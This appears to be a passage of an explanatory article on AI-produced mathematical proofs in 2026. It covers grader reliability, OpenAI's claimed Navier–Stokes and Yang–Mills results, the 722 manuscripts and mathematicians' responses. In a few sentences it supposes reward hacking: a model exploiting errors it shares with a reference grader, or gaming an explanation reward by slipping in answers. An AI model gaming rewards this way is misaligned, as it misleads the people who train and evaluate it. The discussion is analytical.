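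Expert graders don't fully agree with one another either. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USAMO and had two people grade 48 of the solutions, each marked out of seven points. The two gave exactly the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Their agreement scored 0.76 out of 1 on a measure that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements most, higher than any of the 20 models in the study. Disagreements between human graders still limit how precisely anyone can measure a model against them.

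The same error rates are less of a problem when the grader is used for training. If its errors are random, training depends on the gap between the share of correct proofs it passes and the share of wrong proofs it passes. A balanced accuracy of 85.4% means a comfortable gap of about 71 percentage points.

*QED-Nano* (2026), which describes the training of a small proof-writing model, accordingly chose its grader by comparing the advantages that different graders would produce. The candidates hardly differed, but the comparison treated Gemini 3 Pro's grades as correct, so it couldn't reveal mistakes that Gemini and the candidates shared. A model could learn to exploit such mistakes.

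## What happens when AI produces proofs faster than people can check them?

Proof graders still miss too many errors for mathematicians to trust a research proof on a grader's approval alone, so mathematicians also want a formal check or an expert's reading. In autumn 2026, OpenAI began releasing proofs much faster than experts could read them. Most came from a single unreleased model.

### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

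The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations for a three-dimensional fluid can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time, even if the motion starts smoothly. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company started work on September 1, after hearing a rumour that two of these problems had been solved. It assigned groups of AI agents to all the open ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group.

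The official problem description lists four statements, A to D, and settling any one of them would count as a solution. A and B would mean that the fluid always stays smooth, while C and D would mean that it can break down. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so it was looking for a proof and a disproof at the same time.

OpenAI also tried some easier problems. About 100 agents took roughly 50 hours to show that a fluid without viscosity can break down even when no outside force acts on it. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this result. It used Codex, its coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. Partway through, it switched the agents to a newer version of the model.

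On September 5, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof of statement C. The proof shows that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can form a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce the Lean version, which departs from the written proof in places. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on a solution with a colleague at Anthropic, told NPR that he believes OpenAI was tipped off about their approach. OpenAI denies using their work.

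The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in the process. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 700 years to read them all, assuming three-quarters of a word per token. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, though the internal model's cost is unknown.

OpenAI has disclosed very little about how the model learned to do this. Training began on August 28 and was still under way when the company announced the proof. OpenAI says it can't rule out that de-identified data from Buckmaster and his colleague's use of its products helped improve its models. It didn't describe the rewards in this announcement or the one in October. They could have come from answer keys, Lean, proof graders or some mixture, so the model's success isn't evidence for any one of them.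 The agents apparently didn't need a complete Lean proof to find the argument, since a different model wrote the Lean version afterwards.

### 722 manuscripts

On September 21, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On October 6, the company published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, as Mint reports. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

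At two weeks per manuscript, one expert would need nearly 28 years to referee them all. Many people can share the work, but each manuscript needs someone who knows its subject. Two weeks may also be an underestimate. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age (2026) that some long technical papers take years to review.

Lean can do part of this checking. According to Infobae, about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, and Lee puts their number at 300. Together, these figures imply about 700 main results, some 400 of which had only a written argument.

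On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the two related ones. The company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint, which cites Retraction Watch. Together, these are 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, but the true error rate is probably higher because this counts only problems found early.

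Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Suppose 95% of the 400 results without Lean proofs are sound. Then 20 are wrong, and someone has to check all 400 to find them. If a mathematician built a new theorem on five of the 400, the chance that all five were sound would be only 77%. Leslie Ann Goldberg of Oxford warned about this months earlier in the Indian Express article *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. Wrong drafts take little effort to produce, and their errors are likely to spread as other people build on them.

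Mathematicians' reactions to the release varied widely. Michael Douglas of Harvard called it the start of a new era and more important than the Navier–Stokes proof. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other authors. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. One of Lee's colleagues tried to read the paper on a favourite problem of his and said that as a journal editor he would have put it straight in the bin.

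These judgments don't necessarily conflict, because Douglas was talking about the results and Bauerschmidt about the writing, and a correct and important proof can still be almost unreadable.

Editors used to be able to treat bad writing as a warning that a proof might be wrong. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Terence Tao explains that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer, and that AI has "broken that signal". He was worried about wrong proofs that look convincing. The October manuscripts suggest that badly written proofs can also be right, so an editor who rejected the unreadable ones might lose some correct solutions to open problems.

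### Yang–Mills

Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Another Millennium problem is to prove that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof of existence, but not of the mass gap.

The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and the Lean version has about a million lines. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, dates the written proof to September 9 and the finished Lean version to October 16. Formalisation therefore took five weeks, compared with 17 hours for Navier–Stokes.

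The company didn't publish the proof at once. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, it left the release to an outside committee of five, chaired by the physicist David Gross. Its members included Douglas and Arthur Jaffe, who had helped write the official description of the problem.

The committee started with the Lean code. On November 3, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking that the code's definitions and statements matched the standard ones. A week later they said they were satisfied and published the code. They withheld the written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

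On November 25, after much criticism, they released everything else they had, marking each item as unassessed. Douglas and colleagues said the experience had persuaded them that a check before release was worthwhile. The committee found two problems that Lean could not have detected. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. OpenAI's material also didn't properly credit the earlier work behind the construction.

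Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a severe critic of the announcement, argues in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the delay also meant nobody outside could challenge OpenAI's claims for a month. The committee concluded that a group like theirs shouldn't decide its own policy on delays, and that physicists should decide it in an open discussion.

Woit also disputes that the theorem solves the existence half of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he says the proof shows existence only by "compactness", which the official description rules out unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory, such as the mass gap.

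A compactness argument can prove that a limit exists without showing which one it is. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … stays between 0 and 1, so some part of it must approach a limit, but half of the terms give the limit 0 and the other half give 1. In the same way, a physicist can show that a series of approximations to a theory stays within bounds and conclude that some of them approach a limit. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that OpenAI's paper doesn't prove that the limit is unique.

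Lean can't settle this objection, just as it couldn't settle the one about the Navier–Stokes prize. The result may still matter. Edward Witten, who wrote the official description with Jaffe, calls it a "very important milestone". But he says it builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s.

### True but hard to learn from

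Just checking the formal statement and definitions for Yang–Mills took five experts about two weeks. Anyone who wants to use the ideas elsewhere also has to understand the proof.

Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the Navier–Stokes paper doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine or how the ideas connect. He thinks it could advance the field after serious rewriting.

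An earlier AI result offered an idea that was easier to build on. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The model started with a grid in a higher dimension, whose symmetries produce many equal distances, and flattened it onto the plane. Mathematicians outside the company checked the proof, and one of them, Will Sawin, has already improved on the construction, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. He could presumably do so because the central idea was clear enough to work with.

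Even before AI produced proofs, mathematicians had some that nobody fully understood. In 1976, they proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, by having computers check thousands of cases. Kevin Buzzard points out in Live Science that in a paper with 20 authors, each may understand only a part. But each part of such a paper has an author who can answer questions about it, while the 1,147 pages on Yang–Mills have no such author.

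AI can write explanations too. Woit reports that within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into written accounts of the proof. These accounts take little effort to produce, but someone has to check that they match the code.

### What checkable rewards leave out

In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a letter criticising the AI companies. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes their central argument, that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They warned that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could harm mathematics.

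The way these rewards work supports part of their argument. Suppose a model trained by GRPO makes eight attempts at a theorem and Lean accepts four, one that explains its main idea clearly and three that are barely readable. All four get an advantage of +1, so training doesn't favour the clear one. A proof grader like DeepSeek's wouldn't help much, because it scores completeness and rigour, and an unreadable proof can have both.

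Rewards for correct proofs don't favour interesting problems either. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so the theorem's importance doesn't affect the reward. A system that chose its own theorems and earned one point per proof would score highest by choosing easy ones. AlphaProof's matchmaker chose problems of moderate difficulty, regardless of whether they were interesting.

People chose the Millennium problems, and OpenAI's staff decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. It is less clear who chose the October problems. Several mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of them itself, because the questions were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the suspicion is right, the model may have some ability to find good questions. It may also have generated a great many and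 kept the ones it could answer.

Definitions are even harder to reward, because they are neither true nor false. Lean would accept a definition of "pleasant" numbers as those seven more than a square, just as it would accept the definition of a prime. Primes are important because of the theorems people later proved about them, long after anyone could have rewarded the definition. Chen and Jiang call conceptual abstraction the cornerstone of mathematical creation. In physics, the difficulty can start before there is anything to prove. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist quoted by Head Topics, says language models can carry out long technical arguments towards a fixed target, but choosing the right physical principles is a fundamentally different task.

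Checkable rewards could still produce good definitions. A new concept might make a hard theorem provable, and training would then reinforce the concept along with the rest of the proof. DeepSeek-R1-Zero similarly came to check its own work more often without being directly rewarded for it. Checkable rewards do less to encourage clear explanation, since a proof can pass Lean without anyone understanding it.

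A trainer could also try to measure these qualities indirectly. If a weaker model solved 20% of some related problems before reading an explanation and 50% afterwards, the explanation could earn a reward of 0.3. But the writer might raise that score by slipping in the answers, or by writing explanations that help models but confuse people. A definition could earn a reward for shortening other proofs. If it took 20 lines to set up and saved three lines in each of ten proofs, it would save ten lines overall. Shorter proofs aren't always clearer, though. Ratings from mathematicians would be closer to the real goal, but their time is already scarce.

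### Progress on stated problems

None of this has slowed progress on problems that someone has already stated. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems with checkable answers, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problems in between and reduced their number from 50 to 43, but those changes alone could hardly explain the rise.

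Open problems are a stricter test because nobody can have seen the solutions. Besides the Yang–Mills result, OpenAI's October 26 announcement included a claimed proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, Hindustan Times reports. It also included a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems.

Success rates on open problems are much lower than on benchmarks. In spring 2026, Google DeepMind said its AlphaProof Nexus had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%. OpenAI says its model failed to solve thousands of problems. If at least 2,000 went unsolved, and each of the 372 groups of results counts as one solved problem, the model solved at most 16% of what it tried. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too. That would show where the model fails and whether the published results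 are typical or lucky exceptions.

These results don't address the Fields medallists' point, because they measure success at solving problems. The mass gap problem might be a better test of whether a model can supply a missing idea. Witten knows of no earlier work on it comparable to Balaban's work on existence, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

### What the advisory group recommended

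After the medallists' letter, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study. Its nine members include Witten, Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that the members take no money from the AI companies and have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality.

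AGMAI collected over 600 responses from mathematicians and published its recommendations on September 29. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use. The Indian Express' *Mathematicians did not ask for this* reports the group's concern that this practice could create a two-tier system in which the companies advance faster than everyone else.

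If companies go ahead anyway, the group recommends that a mathematician who fully understands a result publish it in the usual way, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. When nobody fully understands a result, the group says the company should do much more of the work itself. It should search the literature for related ideas, even ones its model found independently, and have a model rewrite each proof in the style of a normal paper.

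OpenAI says it drew on this advice for the October 6 release, which came only a week later. It followed some of the recommendations more closely than others:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's release on October 6 |
|---|---|
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | A GitHub repository of its own, while it looks at community-hosted alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a chain of thought, at least in summary, for every result | Ten summaries of the model's reasoning |
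| Give the time taken and the estimated cost | Estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use |
| Formalise as far as possible | Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results |
| Explain how the problems were chosen and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Statistics on the number of problems attempted |
| Fund the work of understanding the results | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

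The group also suggested publishing data that links each part of a written proof to the corresponding Lean code. This would make a mismatch like the one in the Navier–Stokes proof much easier to find.

AGMAI says funding should depend on how important and complex the results are, and that existing nonprofit institutions should decide who receives it so that the companies don't direct how mathematicians study the results. The funding could pay for more expert reading, but it can't quickly increase the number of experts.

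Some mathematicians think the recommendations give the companies too much legitimacy, or at least that OpenAI has used them to gain it. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, says OpenAI ignored the group's first request, to stop testing such problems on internal models. In its statement on the October release, AHM (2026) called the 700 files "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. OpenAI had already said that the advisory group would have no say in how fast it pursued new results.
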